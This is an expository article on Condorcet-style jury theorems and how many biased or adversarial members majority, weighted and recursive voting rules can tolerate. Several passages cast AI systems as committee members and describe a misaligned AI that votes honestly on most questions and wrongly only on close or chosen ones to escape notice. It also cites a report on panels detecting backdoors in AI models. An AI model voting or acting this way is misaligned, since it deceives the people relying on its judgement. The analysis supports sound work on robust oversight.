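# How many biased or adversarial members weighted and simple majority rules can tolerate

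## Voting on a question that has a right answer

Jury theorems are mathematical results about how often a group reaches the correct decision when its members vote. They apply to questions that have a right answer which nobody in the group knows for certain, such as whether a defendant committed the crime, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a program contains a hidden backdoor. They don't apply to a vote on where to eat lunch, because members who want different things are not making mistakes.

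Each member votes once for one of two options, only one of which is correct, and a rule turns the votes into a decision. A member is anything that votes, such as a person, a sensor, a computer or an AI system. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), for example, counts human workers, trained machine-learning models and fixed decision rules as "annotators" whose answers a vote can combine. A member's competence, written p, is the probability that it votes for the correct option.

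Voting helps because members who make mistakes independently rarely all make them at once. If some members ignore the evidence or want the group to get the answer wrong, how much voting still helps depends on how the rule counts votes and what guarantee one wants.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest result in 1785. It assumes that all members have the same competence, meaning the same probability of voting correctly, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that their votes are independent, so learning that one member voted correctly does not change the odds that another did. If such a group decides by majority, the probability of a correct decision rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

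Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, spell out two further conditions, exactly two options and even odds beforehand as to which is correct, and give the formula. For an odd number N of members, with m = (N + 1)/2 votes needed to win, the probability of a correct decision is

$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{N-h}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly h members are right. With eleven members of competence 0.6, six votes win, and the six terms add up to 0.7535, so the majority is right 75.3% of the time. With three such members the figure is 64.8%, and with 101 it is about 98%. Far fewer members are needed when each is more competent. With thirteen members of competence 0.8, the majority is right more than 99% of the time.

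Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that shows why larger groups are more accurate. Two new members can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other side. They are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one, in the ratio p/(1−p). At p = 0.6 this ratio is three to two, and going from nine members to eleven raises accuracy from 73.3% to 75.3%. The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers, because in a very large group the share of correct votes is close to p, which is more than half. Mathematicians knew that law by 1785, so Condorcet's own contribution was the first conclusion, as Mossel (2020) points out in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*.

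The theorem's conclusion reverses when members' competence is below one half. A majority of eleven members with competence 0.4 is right 24.7% of the time, and a larger group does worse. Assuming that members are competent enough requires evidence. In *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) asked how likely a group is to become reliable as it grows if nothing is known about its members, and modelled that ignorance as a spread of competences centred on one half. The probability is zero. This result depends heavily on the centring, and evidence that members tend towards the truth can reverse it.

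When members copy one another or read the same misleading evidence, their votes are not independent, and the accuracy of even a very large group levels off below 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains.

Equal competence is the assumption that real panels most clearly violate. Grofman and colleagues report that an average competence above one half is enough for the majority's accuracy to approach certainty as the group grows. However, accuracy may not rise with each added member, since a newcomer much weaker than the rest can lower it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) invokes Condorcet's theorem for a panel of programs that look for malicious behaviour planted in AI models, while acknowledging that the programs differ in competence. It also cites Romaniega Sancho for the claim that the theorem holds almost surely even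 for voters with no competence, but his proof of that applies to votes weighted by a measure of competence. He proves the opposite for equal votes when competences are centred on one half.

### Three rules and an example committee

*Simple majority* gives every member one vote and picks the option with more than half of the votes. *Weighted majority* gives members unequal weights and picks the option with more than half of the total weight. The *expert rule* gives all the weight to the most competent member.

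Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, compare the rules on a group of five with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The expert rule is right 90% of the time. Simple majority does slightly worse, at 87.7%, because the three weaker members can outvote the two strong ones. Weights of 1/3 for each strong member and 1/9 for each weaker one bring accuracy to 92.7%. The strong pair holds two-thirds of the weight, so when they agree they settle the matter. When they split, which happens 18% of the time, the other three decide and are right 64.8% of the time, whereas following one of two disagreeing experts is right half the time. Weak members are worth listening to precisely when the strong ones disagree. (For honest, independent members of known competence the best weights are the log-odds weights, ln(p/(1−p)).)

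Suppose a committee has ten members of competence 0.6 and one AI system of measured competence 0.99. The committee is right 99% of the time under the expert rule but 83.2% of the time under simple majority, because the AI system's vote matters only when the other ten split five to five, which happens about one time in five. This difference of about 16 percentage points is the case for giving the AI system more than one vote. However, the 0.99 is measured on past questions, and a system with that record could still vote quite differently on a question where its goals differ from the committee's.

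### Four kinds of member

An *honest* member reports its own best judgement, whether or not that judgement is right. A *random* member votes by coin toss. A *biased* member, or partisan, votes for the same option whatever the evidence. An *adversarial* member votes to make the group decide wrongly. It may know how the others vote, and it may coordinate with other adversaries. These four types are enough to show how a member affects a vote, though researchers who study paid labelling use finer lists. *GPM* (2020) recounts a scheme of eight types, with separate entries for positive and negative bias.

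Suppose the ten members of competence 0.6 stay put and each kind of member takes the eleventh seat in turn. The rule is simple majority, and options A and B are equally likely to be correct. The committee is then right this often:

| Eleventh member | When A is correct | When B is correct | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, competence 0.99 | 83.2% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Honest, competence 0.6 | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
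| Random | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Biased towards A | 83.4% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| Adversarial, always wrong | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The random member does little harm. Ten honest members and one random member are exactly as accurate as nine honest members. The partisan has the same average accuracy as the random member, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but the partisan does harm only when B is correct. Replacing an honest member of competence 0.6 with the adversary lowers the group's accuracy by twelve percentage points.

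In large groups, random votes cancel out enough that a small fixed share of members who know the answer can carry the majority, a result that Romaniega Sancho discusses under the name "miracle of aggregation". The effect is weaker in small groups, as *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) shows. The study added random labellers to real datasets until harmful workers supplied half of all labels, and on two of the datasets the accuracy of simple majority fell as the number of random labellers grew. It also tested colluding workers who all gave the same label, but that label was drawn at random, so the colluders agreed with one another without aiming at a wrong answer. Adversaries who know the truth would do more damage.

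Models differ in how much an adversary knows. The adversaries in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) see the data and may answer however they like, but they do not see the honest answers. A limit that holds against them may fail against a stronger adversary that also sees the other votes.

### Incompetence and misalignment

An incompetent member makes errors at random, so some of them fall on lopsided votes, where they change nothing. A *misaligned* member has goals that differ from the group's, so it may vote honestly on most questions and act as a partisan or an adversary on a few. If it can guess how the others will vote, it can vote wrongly only when the decision is close.

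Skill also has opposite effects in the two cases. A more competent adversary does more harm because it is better at identifying the right answer and voting against it. If an ordinary member of competence 0.6 votes against its own judgement, it is right 40% of the time, and the eleven-member group's chance of being right drops from 75.3% to 71.3%. If the AI system of competence 0.99 does the same, the committee's chance drops from 83.2% to 63.5%.

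According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard jury models assume that all members want the group to decide correctly, so they leave out biased and adversarial members. Even with that shared aim, members may not vote honestly. A juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty may reason that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. Since four competent colleagues would then favour innocence, she may conclude that she should vote to acquit. If all nine jurors believe the defendant is guilty and reason this way, the jury acquits.

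Experiments can partly settle whether AI systems fail more like incompetent members or more like partisans. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) generally took at least thirty samples of a model's answer to each question and split the error into bias (settling on a particular wrong answer) and variance (scattering among answers). Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, answers became more scattered the longer the models reasoned. On the hardest general-knowledge questions, variance made up at least as large a share of the error in bigger models as in smaller ones.

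Taken at face value, this suggests that a capable AI member's mistakes are more random than biased. That gives a committee little reassurance, partly because the models date from 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them. More importantly, bias in this sense is not evidence of a goal, since a model can repeat the same mistake out of ignorance. A model that deliberately votes wrongly on only a few chosen questions would also barely change an average.

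### Three meanings of "how many can it tolerate?"

A tolerance threshold is the largest number, share or weight of bad (biased or adversarial) members a group can have while a stated guarantee still holds. People who ask how many a group can tolerate may mean any of three guarantees.

- **Can the bad members ever change the result?** This is a worst-case question, and a single arrangement of honest votes that lets them through is enough for a yes. Work on Byzantine faults, where a participant in a computer network may behave arbitrarily, asks for guarantees against the worst case.
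- **How likely are they to change it?** The answer needs the honest members' competences, because those determine how often the honest vote is close.
- **Does the group still become reliable as it grows?** This is Condorcet's limit with bad members mixed in.

*Designing Stable Elections* (2020) examines how well voting rules preserve an outcome when an adversary alters votes and when chance alters them. Simple majority does best in both cases, at least for large electorates and among rules that favour neither candidate and give no single voter a large influence. But in the model of chance corruption, voters choose by coin toss and neither candidate is the correct one, so the theorem covers only whether the outcome changes, not whether it is correct.

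A five-member example from Grofman and colleagues shows how much the three answers can differ. Three honest members have competence 0.8, and two bad members always vote for the wrong option. The bad members reverse the result whenever the honest members split two to one in favour of the correct option, which happens in 38.4% of cases. A single bad member could only have forced a tie. The honest members alone would be right 89.6% of the time. The full group is right 51.2% of the time, still slightly more often than not.

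The effect of enlarging the group depends on whether the number of bad members or their share stays fixed. If there are still only two bad members as honest ones join, accuracy tends to 1, and a group of twenty-five is right more than 99% of the time. If the bad members remain two-fifths of the group, average competence stays at 0.48, just under one half, and accuracy tends to 0, falling to 43.6% with fifteen members and 39.8% with twenty-five.

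## How many biased or adversarial members simple majority tolerates

The two-fifths share of adversaries in the last example is slightly too large for a group whose honest members have competence 0.8. The share that a growing group can tolerate depends only on how competent its honest members are.

Suppose that a share b of the members always votes wrongly and that the others are honest, vote independently and have competence p. In a large group the share of correct votes settles close to (1−b)p. The majority becomes reliable if that share is above one half:

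$$(1-b)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b < 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

The same condition follows from counting votes. An honest member adds p − (1−p) = 2p−1 votes on average to the correct option's lead, and an adversary subtracts one. Canceling one adversary therefore takes 1/(2p−1) honest members.

| Competence of honest members | Share of adversaries tolerated | Honest members needed to cancel one adversary |
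|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9% | 10 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 49% | 1.02 |

Simple majority can tolerate biased or adversarial members making up close to half the group only if the honest members are almost always right. The tolerated share falls toward zero as the honest members' accuracy approaches 50%, because their votes then produce a lead of only about the square root of the group's size, and a bloc that large can overturn it. The 33% at p = 0.75 matches the one-third limit for Byzantine faults in computer networks by coincidence, since that limit does not depend on competence.

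These figures assume adversaries who always know the right answer. If they identify it only with probability q and each votes against its own judgement, they are accidentally right 1−q of the time, and the condition becomes

$$b < \frac{p-\tfrac12}{p+q-1}$$

If honest members have competence 0.6, simple majority tolerates 17% adversaries when the adversaries know the answer, 25% when they would be right 80% of the time, and 50% when their competence is also 0.6. Adversaries who act separately and know no more than the honest members therefore need a majority to win.

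### From eleven members to a thousand

The threshold describes what happens as the group grows without limit. The next table gives the accuracy of finite groups whose honest members have competence 0.6, with the number of adversaries in brackets.

| Group size | No adversaries | About one in ten | About one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75.3% | 63.3% (1) | 48.3% (2) |
| 101 | 98% | 81% (10) | 34% (20) |
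| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99.7% (100) | 8% (200) |

With a threshold of 17%, a larger group is more accurate if one in ten members is biased or adversarial, but more likely to be wrong if one in five is.

A group can stay within its tolerance and still perform badly. Eleven members with one adversary among them are barely more accurate than one honest member deciding alone. Large groups also perform badly near the threshold. A group of 1,001 with 166 adversaries is within its tolerance but is right only about 51% of the time. To keep its accuracy above 95%, it can have at most about 125 adversaries.

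Higher competence among honest members helps a great deal, even in small groups. If the honest members of an eleven-member group have competence 0.9, the group is right 99.2% of the time with two adversaries and 85.0% with four. With five adversaries, its accuracy drops to 53.1%, because all six honest members must be right.

### Partisans and random voters

A partisan for option A votes like an adversary when B is correct and like a perfectly informed member when A is correct. If simple majority must be reliable in both cases, it can therefore tolerate no more partisans for one side than adversaries. If 200 of the 1,001 members are partisans for A and the rest are honest with competence 0.6, the group is right about 8% of the time when B is correct and practically always when A is correct. Its accuracy averages about 54% if the two cases are equally likely, but it picks A almost regardless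 of which option is correct.

Partisans on opposite sides cancel, one for one. Write a for the share of members committed to A, c for the share committed to B, and h for the share of honest members. A large group is reliable in both cases if

$$|a-c| < h\,(2p-1)$$

The left side is the larger camp's lead over the smaller one, and the right side is the lead that the honest members give the correct option. The imbalance between the camps matters much more than their size. With 400 partisans on each side, 201 honest members of competence 0.6 decide the vote, and the group is still right about 99.8% of the time even though four out of five members ignore the evidence. If the same group instead has 300 partisans for A and 200 for B, it has far fewer partisans but does much worse. The honest members' expected lead is about 100 votes, roughly equal to the gap between the camps, so when B is correct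 the group is right only about half the time.

Random votes favour neither side on average, but they add noise, so the group has to be larger to reach the same accuracy. A group of 401 in which half the members vote by coin toss and half have competence 0.6 is about as accurate as a group of 101 in which every member has competence 0.6.

Random voters also reduce the share of adversaries that simple majority can tolerate. If a share r of the group votes at random, the tolerated share falls to (1−r) times its former value. With honest competence of 0.6, it falls from about 17% to about 8% when half the group votes at random. It would be the same 8% of the original group if the random voters abstained, because in both cases fewer honest members are available to outvote the adversaries.

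### Average competence in large groups

All these cases follow from a theorem in Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, which drops Condorcet's assumption that all members are equally competent but keeps the others, including independence. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 if average competence is above one half and to 0 if it is below. An adversary counts in the average as 0, a random voter as 0.5, and a partisan as 1 or 0 depending on which option is correct.

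When average competence is exactly one half, the limiting probability that the majority is right depends on how competence is spread among the members, and it can lie anywhere between about 0.39 and 0.61. The upper figure comes from a group in which just under half of the members are always wrong and the rest, a bare majority, are almost always right. The group is right only when every member of that majority is right, and the probability of this tends to e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, as the group grows. Swapping right and wrong in this example gives the lower figure.

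Small groups can depart from the theorem in the same way. In the group of eleven with five adversaries and six members of competence 0.9, the average competence is 0.49, yet the majority is right 53.1% of the time. Owen and colleagues give a three-member case in which one member is always wrong and two have competence 0.72. The average is 0.48, and the group is right 51.8% of the time. In their opposite case, one member is always right and two have competence 0.28. The average is 0.52, but the group is right only 48.2% of the time. They also calculated how best to distribute a fixed total of competence in a group of thirteen. Spreading it equally is best when the total is below 6.16. When the total is between 6.30 and 7, it is best to concentrate it in seven members and leave the other six always wrong.

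The independence assumption can fail when members are misaligned, because they can all vote wrongly on the same question. Average competence therefore has to exceed one half on each question, not just across all questions. Suppose that everyone in a large group has competence 0.6 when voting honestly, but 30% of the members vote honestly on nine questions out of ten and all vote wrongly on the tenth. Competence averaged over all questions is 0.58, but on the tenth question only 42% of the votes are correct, and the group is almost certainly wrong. Its accuracy tends to 90% instead of 100%, and the errors fall on exactly the questions that the misaligned members chose.

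A group's organisers rarely know every member's competence, so they may have to estimate how likely the group is to pass the test. Romaniega Sancho found that this probability is zero when beliefs about competence centre on one half, but notes that the result is less obvious than it sounds. If all members share one unknown competence, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the group becomes reliable half the time. If each member's competence is instead drawn separately from that range, high and low values offset one another, the average tends to one half, and the group does not become reliable however large it grows.

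He also shows that evidence that shifts those beliefs in either direction makes success almost certain or almost impossible. The threshold can therefore also be read as a limit on the share of adversaries in the population from which a group recruits at random. Suppose 10% of that population are adversaries and the rest have competence 0.6. A recruit's expected competence is then 0.54, and a large enough group will almost surely be reliable. If 20% are adversaries, expected competence falls to 0.48, and a large enough group will almost surely be wrong.

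### Honest members who allow for partisans

So far, honest members have voted as they judged best. If they know that partisans are present, they can do much better.

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) starts with an election that has no partisans. Voters choose between the status quo and an alternative, and they all prefer the alternative if its cost is low and the status quo if its cost is high. At least one voter knows the cost. The others know only that it is high with probability 0.9, so the status quo looks like the obvious vote. But if all the other uninformed voters choose the status quo, an uninformed voter's ballot can change the result only when somebody else has voted for the alternative, and informed voters do that only when the cost is low. An uninformed voter who reasons this way would switch to the alternative. If all of them switched, they would have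 the same reason to switch back.

Uninformed voters can solve the problem by abstaining, which leaves the decision to informed voters. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call the underlying effect the swing voter's curse. An uninformed voter who is indifferent between the two options does strictly better by abstaining than by voting for either, even when voting takes no effort, because a vote that changes the outcome is more likely to cancel an informed vote than to support one.

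If all uninformed voters abstained, the candidate with more partisans would win. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that enough uninformed voters instead vote for the other candidate to cancel that lead, and the rest abstain. In their example, 36% of the electorate are partisans for one candidate, 28% are partisans for the other, and 36% are independents who want whichever candidate is right. One independent in ten knows which that is. Uninformed voters making up 8% of the electorate vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, which brings both sides to 36%, and the remaining uninformed voters, about 24%, abstain. The informed independents, 3.6% of the electorate, then decide the election. If the uninformed had voted at random instead, the eight-point partisan lead would have outweighed the informed votes every time.

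In a large electorate this works whenever the partisan lead is smaller than the share of independents, so simple majority can tolerate a one-sided bloc of any size below half. It tolerates far less when the other members ignore the bloc. For example, a member who knows the answer one time in five and otherwise guesses has competence 0.6, and a group of such members who ignore the bloc can tolerate one of about 17%. Suppose instead that the bloc is 45% of the group and always votes for A. Honest members who know the answer make up 11% of the group, and honest members who don't make up 44%. If all the uninformed members vote for B, B wins by 55 to 45 when B is correct. When A is correct, the informed members vote with the bloc and A wins by 56 to 44.

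The result needs several premises:

- The honest members all want the same thing, and each can tell whether it is informed.
- They know roughly how many partisans each side has, although not the exact numbers.
- Abstaining is possible, and members with the same aims and information follow the same strategy.
- The partisans stay on their side whatever the others do.

The model also assumes that informed voters are never wrong, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer say this only simplifies the analysis. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) studies members whose expertise varies by degrees and finds that the moderately well informed keep voting even in very large electorates. Turnout in its simple examples is around 50 to 60%. Members abstain when their votes would make the group less accurate, so compulsory voting would lower its accuracy. This result also requires broadly shared aims,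 because members have no reason to defer to an expert who wants something else.

Whether people vote this way is less clear. The experiment in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) varied the share of partisans, and uninformed subjects adjusted their votes in the direction theory predicts, but by less. Turnout, margins of victory and decision quality still came close to the predictions. McMurray cites further laboratory support, but also an experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which subjects failed to vote strategically in a very simple setting.

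Partial adjustment may be enough. In the example with 36% and 28% partisans, the right candidate wins as long as the uninformed votes for the weaker camp total between 4.4% and 11.6% of the electorate. This range would be narrower with fewer informed voters.

Without the premise that similar members behave alike, a large group can fail to become reliable even if it has no partisans and everybody wants the right answer. Heese and Lauermann (2024) describe such a group in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem without Symmetry*. Three members vote on their evidence. Of the others, half always vote for A and half always vote for B, so their votes cancel and the three decide. If each of the three has competence 0.6, the group is right 64.8% of the time, however large it is.

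No member gains by changing its vote. The vote of a member who is supposed to choose A whatever its evidence matters only if two of the three deciding members favoured A and one favoured B. Even if its own evidence points to B, there are then two signals on each side, so it has no reason to prefer B. The same reasoning, with A and B swapped, applies to the members who always vote for B.

Heese and Lauermann prove that this failure disappears if every member has some chance, however small, of being a partisan for A and some chance of being a partisan for B. In every equilibrium (an arrangement in which no member gains by changing their own strategy), a large group then almost surely makes the choice that a fully informed majority would make. The possible partisans limit how much two members can differ in what they infer from their vote being decisive, so it is no longer reasonable for one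 member to always vote for A while another with the same aims always votes for B.

The theorem still requires strong assumptions. The expected share of partisans on each side must be below one half. Preferences and evidence must be independent across members, no member's evidence can be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless, and members must differ smoothly in how much evidence they need. Partisans vote for their own side. All other members want A in the same state of the world and B in the other, so the theorem does not cover adversaries.

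### Adversaries who also vote strategically

Kim and Fey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, added independent voters with opposing preferences. The honest voters, called matchers, want candidate 0 in state 0 and candidate 1 in state 1, while the added voters, called nonmatchers, want the reverse. The model assumes that the same fraction of each group knows the true state, matchers outnumber nonmatchers, candidate 0 has more partisans than candidate 1, and state 0 is more likely beforehand. Without nonmatchers, the model is the same as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's and gives the same result. This is somewhat reassuring because Fey and Kim (2000), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, had dealt with an error in the original paper.

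Kim and Fey's results imply that the correct candidate almost surely wins a large election if the matchers outnumber the nonmatchers by more than one side's lead among partisans. If the partisans are evenly split, the nonmatchers, who are the adversaries here, can be almost as numerous as the matchers. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for adversaries who act separately and know no more than anyone else.

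Kim and Fey emphasise a failure that occurs when the partisan lead is larger than that. In one of their examples, 30% of voters are partisans for candidate 0, 1% are partisans for candidate 1, 35% are matchers and 34% are nonmatchers, and one voter in ten knows the state. In state 1, 64% of the electorate supports candidate 0, who can still lose by 49.93% of the votes cast to 50.07%. The uninformed nonmatchers all vote for candidate 1, which offsets the partisans, and nearly all of the uninformed matchers abstain. The informed matchers then decide the result because they slightly outnumber the informed nonmatchers. The majority that prefers the losing candidate can be as large as two-thirds.

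Kim and Fey count this as a failure because a fully informed electorate would have chosen candidate 0. If the question has a right answer, however, it is a success, because candidate 1 is the correct choice in state 1 and wins even though a majority, made up of partisans and adversaries, opposes candidate 1. The success is unreliable because the same electorate has another equilibrium in which candidate 0 wins in both states. The equilibrium that favours the correct candidate would also disappear if more than about 15% of voters knew the state, instead of 10%.

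Adversaries do far more damage when they can coordinate. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, consider a housing tax that may raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it raises rents, tenants want it if it lowers them, and nobody knows which it will do. Each resident receives an independent clue, everybody knows how reliable the clues are, and residents with the same interest can coordinate their votes.

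Tenants in the minority have no better information than the landlords, but like partisans who can choose their side, they can all vote for one option and win in one of the two states. If the landlords knew which option the tenants had chosen, they could offset those votes, as in the election with the 45% bloc, but the tenants could then switch to the other option. Deng and colleagues prove that in a large group the majority gets what it wants only if its share exceeds 1/(2M), where M is the largest share of its own members it can get to vote correctly in both states. Below that level there is no stable outcome, because one side can always gain by changing its plan.

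When the clues are equally accurate in both states, M equals p. The minority's share must then stay below 1 − 1/(2p), the same limit as for adversaries who know the answer. At a competence of 0.6, simple majority therefore tolerates only 17% of members being adversaries who know no more than the others if those adversaries coordinate, compared with one half if they don't.

Uneven clues make M harder to work out. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, each resident has a 75% chance of getting a "rise" clue if rents will rise and a 50% chance if they will fall. If landlords follow their clues, 75% of them vote correctly when rents will rise, but only half do when rents will fall. They do better by always voting against the tax when the clue says "fall" and voting for it only 80% of the time when the clue says "rise". Then 60% vote correctly in either state, and landlords must make up more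 than 83% of the residents. Deng and colleagues also design a voting procedure that sometimes works with a smaller majority than simple majority rule needs. They prove that, under some mild technical assumptions, no procedure works below this new procedure's threshold.

### Members who disagree only on some questions

*Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) shows that the possibility of disagreement can ruin a vote even when everyone actually agrees on the question.

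In his model, the quality difference between two options is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Everyone prefers A if it is below π, and everyone prefers B if it is above 1−π. In between, on average half the members prefer A and half prefer B. Each member knows its own leaning and gets one clue, which favours B with a probability equal to the quality difference. Every member must vote, and those who lean towards A and those who lean towards B follow mirror-image strategies.

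If the chance of disagreement, 1−2π, is at least one third, every member ignores its clue and votes by leaning. A clue in favour of B raises a member's estimate of the value from 1/2 to 2/3, but a member who leans towards A wants B only if the estimate is above 1−π, which is then at least 2/3. Other members' votes carry no information about the value because they reflect only leanings. The two leanings are equally likely, so B wins with probability 1/2 even when it is better for everyone, and enlarging the group doesn't help.

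When the chance of disagreement is smaller, some members do follow clues that go against their leaning. But if everyone followed clues, a tied vote would suggest a value near one half, where members disagree, and each member would want to go back to its leaning. Odora proves that in large groups the share of members who vote against their leaning shrinks towards zero for any chance of disagreement, however small. His proof that the group fails to become reliable covers only chances of at least one third. Below one third, members use their clues less as the group grows, but there are also more members, and his theorem leaves open which effect is larger.

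## Small coalitions when the honest votes are nearly even

Simple majority tolerates a fixed share of adversaries only when honest members are informed. When honest members know almost nothing, their votes split like tosses of a fair coin, and a bloc containing a tiny share of the group can usually decide the result.

### Why about √n members are enough

Count each vote for A as +1 and each vote for B as −1, so that the total is A's lead. A coin-toss vote averages 0 and has variance 1. The variances of independent votes add up, so the lead among n honest members averages 0 and has a standard deviation of √n. In a large group it closely follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. If k further members all vote for A, then A wins unless the honest members favour B by more than k votes, so

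$$P(\text{bloc wins}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean.

With 10,000 honest members, the standard deviation of their margin is 100 votes, so a bloc of 100 wins about 84% of the time and a bloc of 200 about 98%. The share needed for an 84% chance of winning shrinks as the group grows, from 1% among 10,000 members to 0.1% among a million. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, pointed out in 1946 that a "resolute" bloc can control a much larger number of indifferent voters in this way.

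A small coalition can change the result only if the honest votes are very close to even. With 10,000 honest members of competence 0.505, the correct option's average lead, n(2p−1), is 100 votes. A bloc of 100 adversaries exactly cancels that lead, so the group is right half the time. At competence 0.6 the lead is 2,000 votes, and the same bloc practically never changes the result. A bloc of about √n members is a threat only if competence is within roughly 1/√n of one half, which is 0.01 for 10,000 members and 0.001 for a million. Large groups are rarely that uninformed on every question, but they may well be on the hardest ones, and a misaligned bloc can vote honestly on the rest.

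### Influence

A member's influence is the probability that its vote changes the result when all the others vote by coin toss. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2000), in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions And Applications to Percolation*, credit the idea to the computer scientists Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial.

Under simple majority, a member's vote changes the outcome only if the other votes are tied. The chance of this is the member's influence, which is about √(2/(πn)) in a large group of n members. It is 24.6% in a group of eleven, 0.8% with 10,000 members, and about one in 12,500 with a hundred million. Under a rule where one member always decides the outcome, that member has an influence of 1 and the others have an influence of 0.

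A bloc that always votes together works like one member with a large weight. Suppose one member has weight 100 and 10,000 others have weight 1. The heavy member holds about 1% of the total weight, but its vote decides the result whenever the others are within 100 votes of a tie, which is about 68% of the time. It gets the option it wants in all those cases and half of the rest, which is 84% of the time, as before.

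A member's influence need not be proportional to its weight. Setting abstentions aside, the United Nations Security Council passes a resolution if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others vote for it. This rule is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each permanent member has seven votes, each other member has one, and a resolution needs 39 votes to pass. The counts in *Designing Stable Elections* give a permanent member about ten times the influence of a non-permanent one, although it has only seven times the weight.

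### Flipping a coin together

Ben-Or and Linial were studying a problem called collective coin flipping, in which the members of a group want to agree on one random bit, a 0 or a 1, although some of them may be trying to rig the result. Filmus, Hatami and colleagues (2019) explain in *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* that computers in a network can use such a shared coin to reach agreement faster when some of them are faulty.

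A group that may have dishonest members can't rely on one member to toss a coin for everyone, so each member tosses its own coin and broadcasts the outcome, and a rule combines these bits into a result. The bad members can coordinate, have unlimited computing power, and can wait to see all the honest bits before choosing their own. A good rule stops them from pushing the result far from fifty-fifty. If everybody broadcasts only once, any such rule is also a way of voting between two options.

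Simple majority among n members resists only blocs of up to about √n. Ben-Or and Linial found that recursive majority of three resists larger blocs. Members vote in groups of three, the results of three groups go to another majority vote, and this continues until one result remains.

With 6,561 members, recursive majority has eight levels of voting. A member's vote matters only if the other two votes disagree at every level, so its influence is 1/2⁸, or 0.4%, compared with 1% under simple majority. A bloc of 81 members wins at most 66% of the time, wherever its members are placed, while under simple majority it would win 84% of the time. In general, recursive majority resists blocs of up to about n^0.63 members, according to the table of known rules in *Resilient functions* (Ivanov and Viola, 2024).

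Miklós Ajtai and Linial later showed that some rules resist blocs of about n/(log n)² members. They used random choices to prove that such rules exist, but gave no efficient way to compute one. Meka (2015), in *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial*, built one that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

These rules divide the members into small teams, called tribes, in many different ways. A division passes if at least one of its tribes votes 1 unanimously, and the result is 1 only if every division passes. To force a 1, the bloc has to complete a unanimous tribe in each division that would otherwise fail, but a tribe with only a few bloc members still depends on the random votes of several honest members. To force a 0, the bloc has to break every unanimous tribe in some division, but a typical division has several, and a small bloc is unlikely to have a member in all of them.

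Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Linial had already proved in 1988 that no rule for one-bit votes can do much better. If both results are about equally likely, some member has an influence of at least a constant times (log n)/n. A bloc can therefore be built one member at a time, at least under rules where an extra vote for 1 never changes the result to 0. Fixing the most influential member's vote raises the chance of the desired result by half that member's influence, and the theorem then applies again to the remaining members. Each step gains on the order of (log n)/n, so a bloc of on the order of n/log n members can make the result almost certain.

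The gap between n/(log n)² and n/log n is still open, and Ivanov and Viola call improving on Ajtai and Linial's rule a long-standing open problem. The next table gives the values of these formulas, using base-2 logarithms.

| Group size | Simple majority, √n | Recursive majority, n^0.63 | Ajtai and Linial, n/(log n)² | Always enough for control, n/log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 330 | 57 | 750 |
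| 1 million | 1,000 | 6,100 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 32,000 | 480,000 | 1.1 million | 33 million |

The theorems leave out constant factors, so these figures show how the limits grow, not the actual limits for a particular group. Ajtai and Linial's rule has a clear advantage only in enormous groups. For a committee, or even a group of 10,000, the formulas do not show that it beats simple majority.

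### Longer messages and several rounds

If members can send more than one bit, such as a number, a small bloc may be able to force one result but not the other. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, illustrate this with a rule in which each of n members picks a number from 0 to n−1, and the result is 1 if nobody picks 0. When all members of a large group pick honestly at random, the result is 1 about 37% of the time. Any single member can force the result to be 0 by picking 0. But a small bloc can hardly raise the chance of a 1, because it cannot stop an honest member from picking 0.

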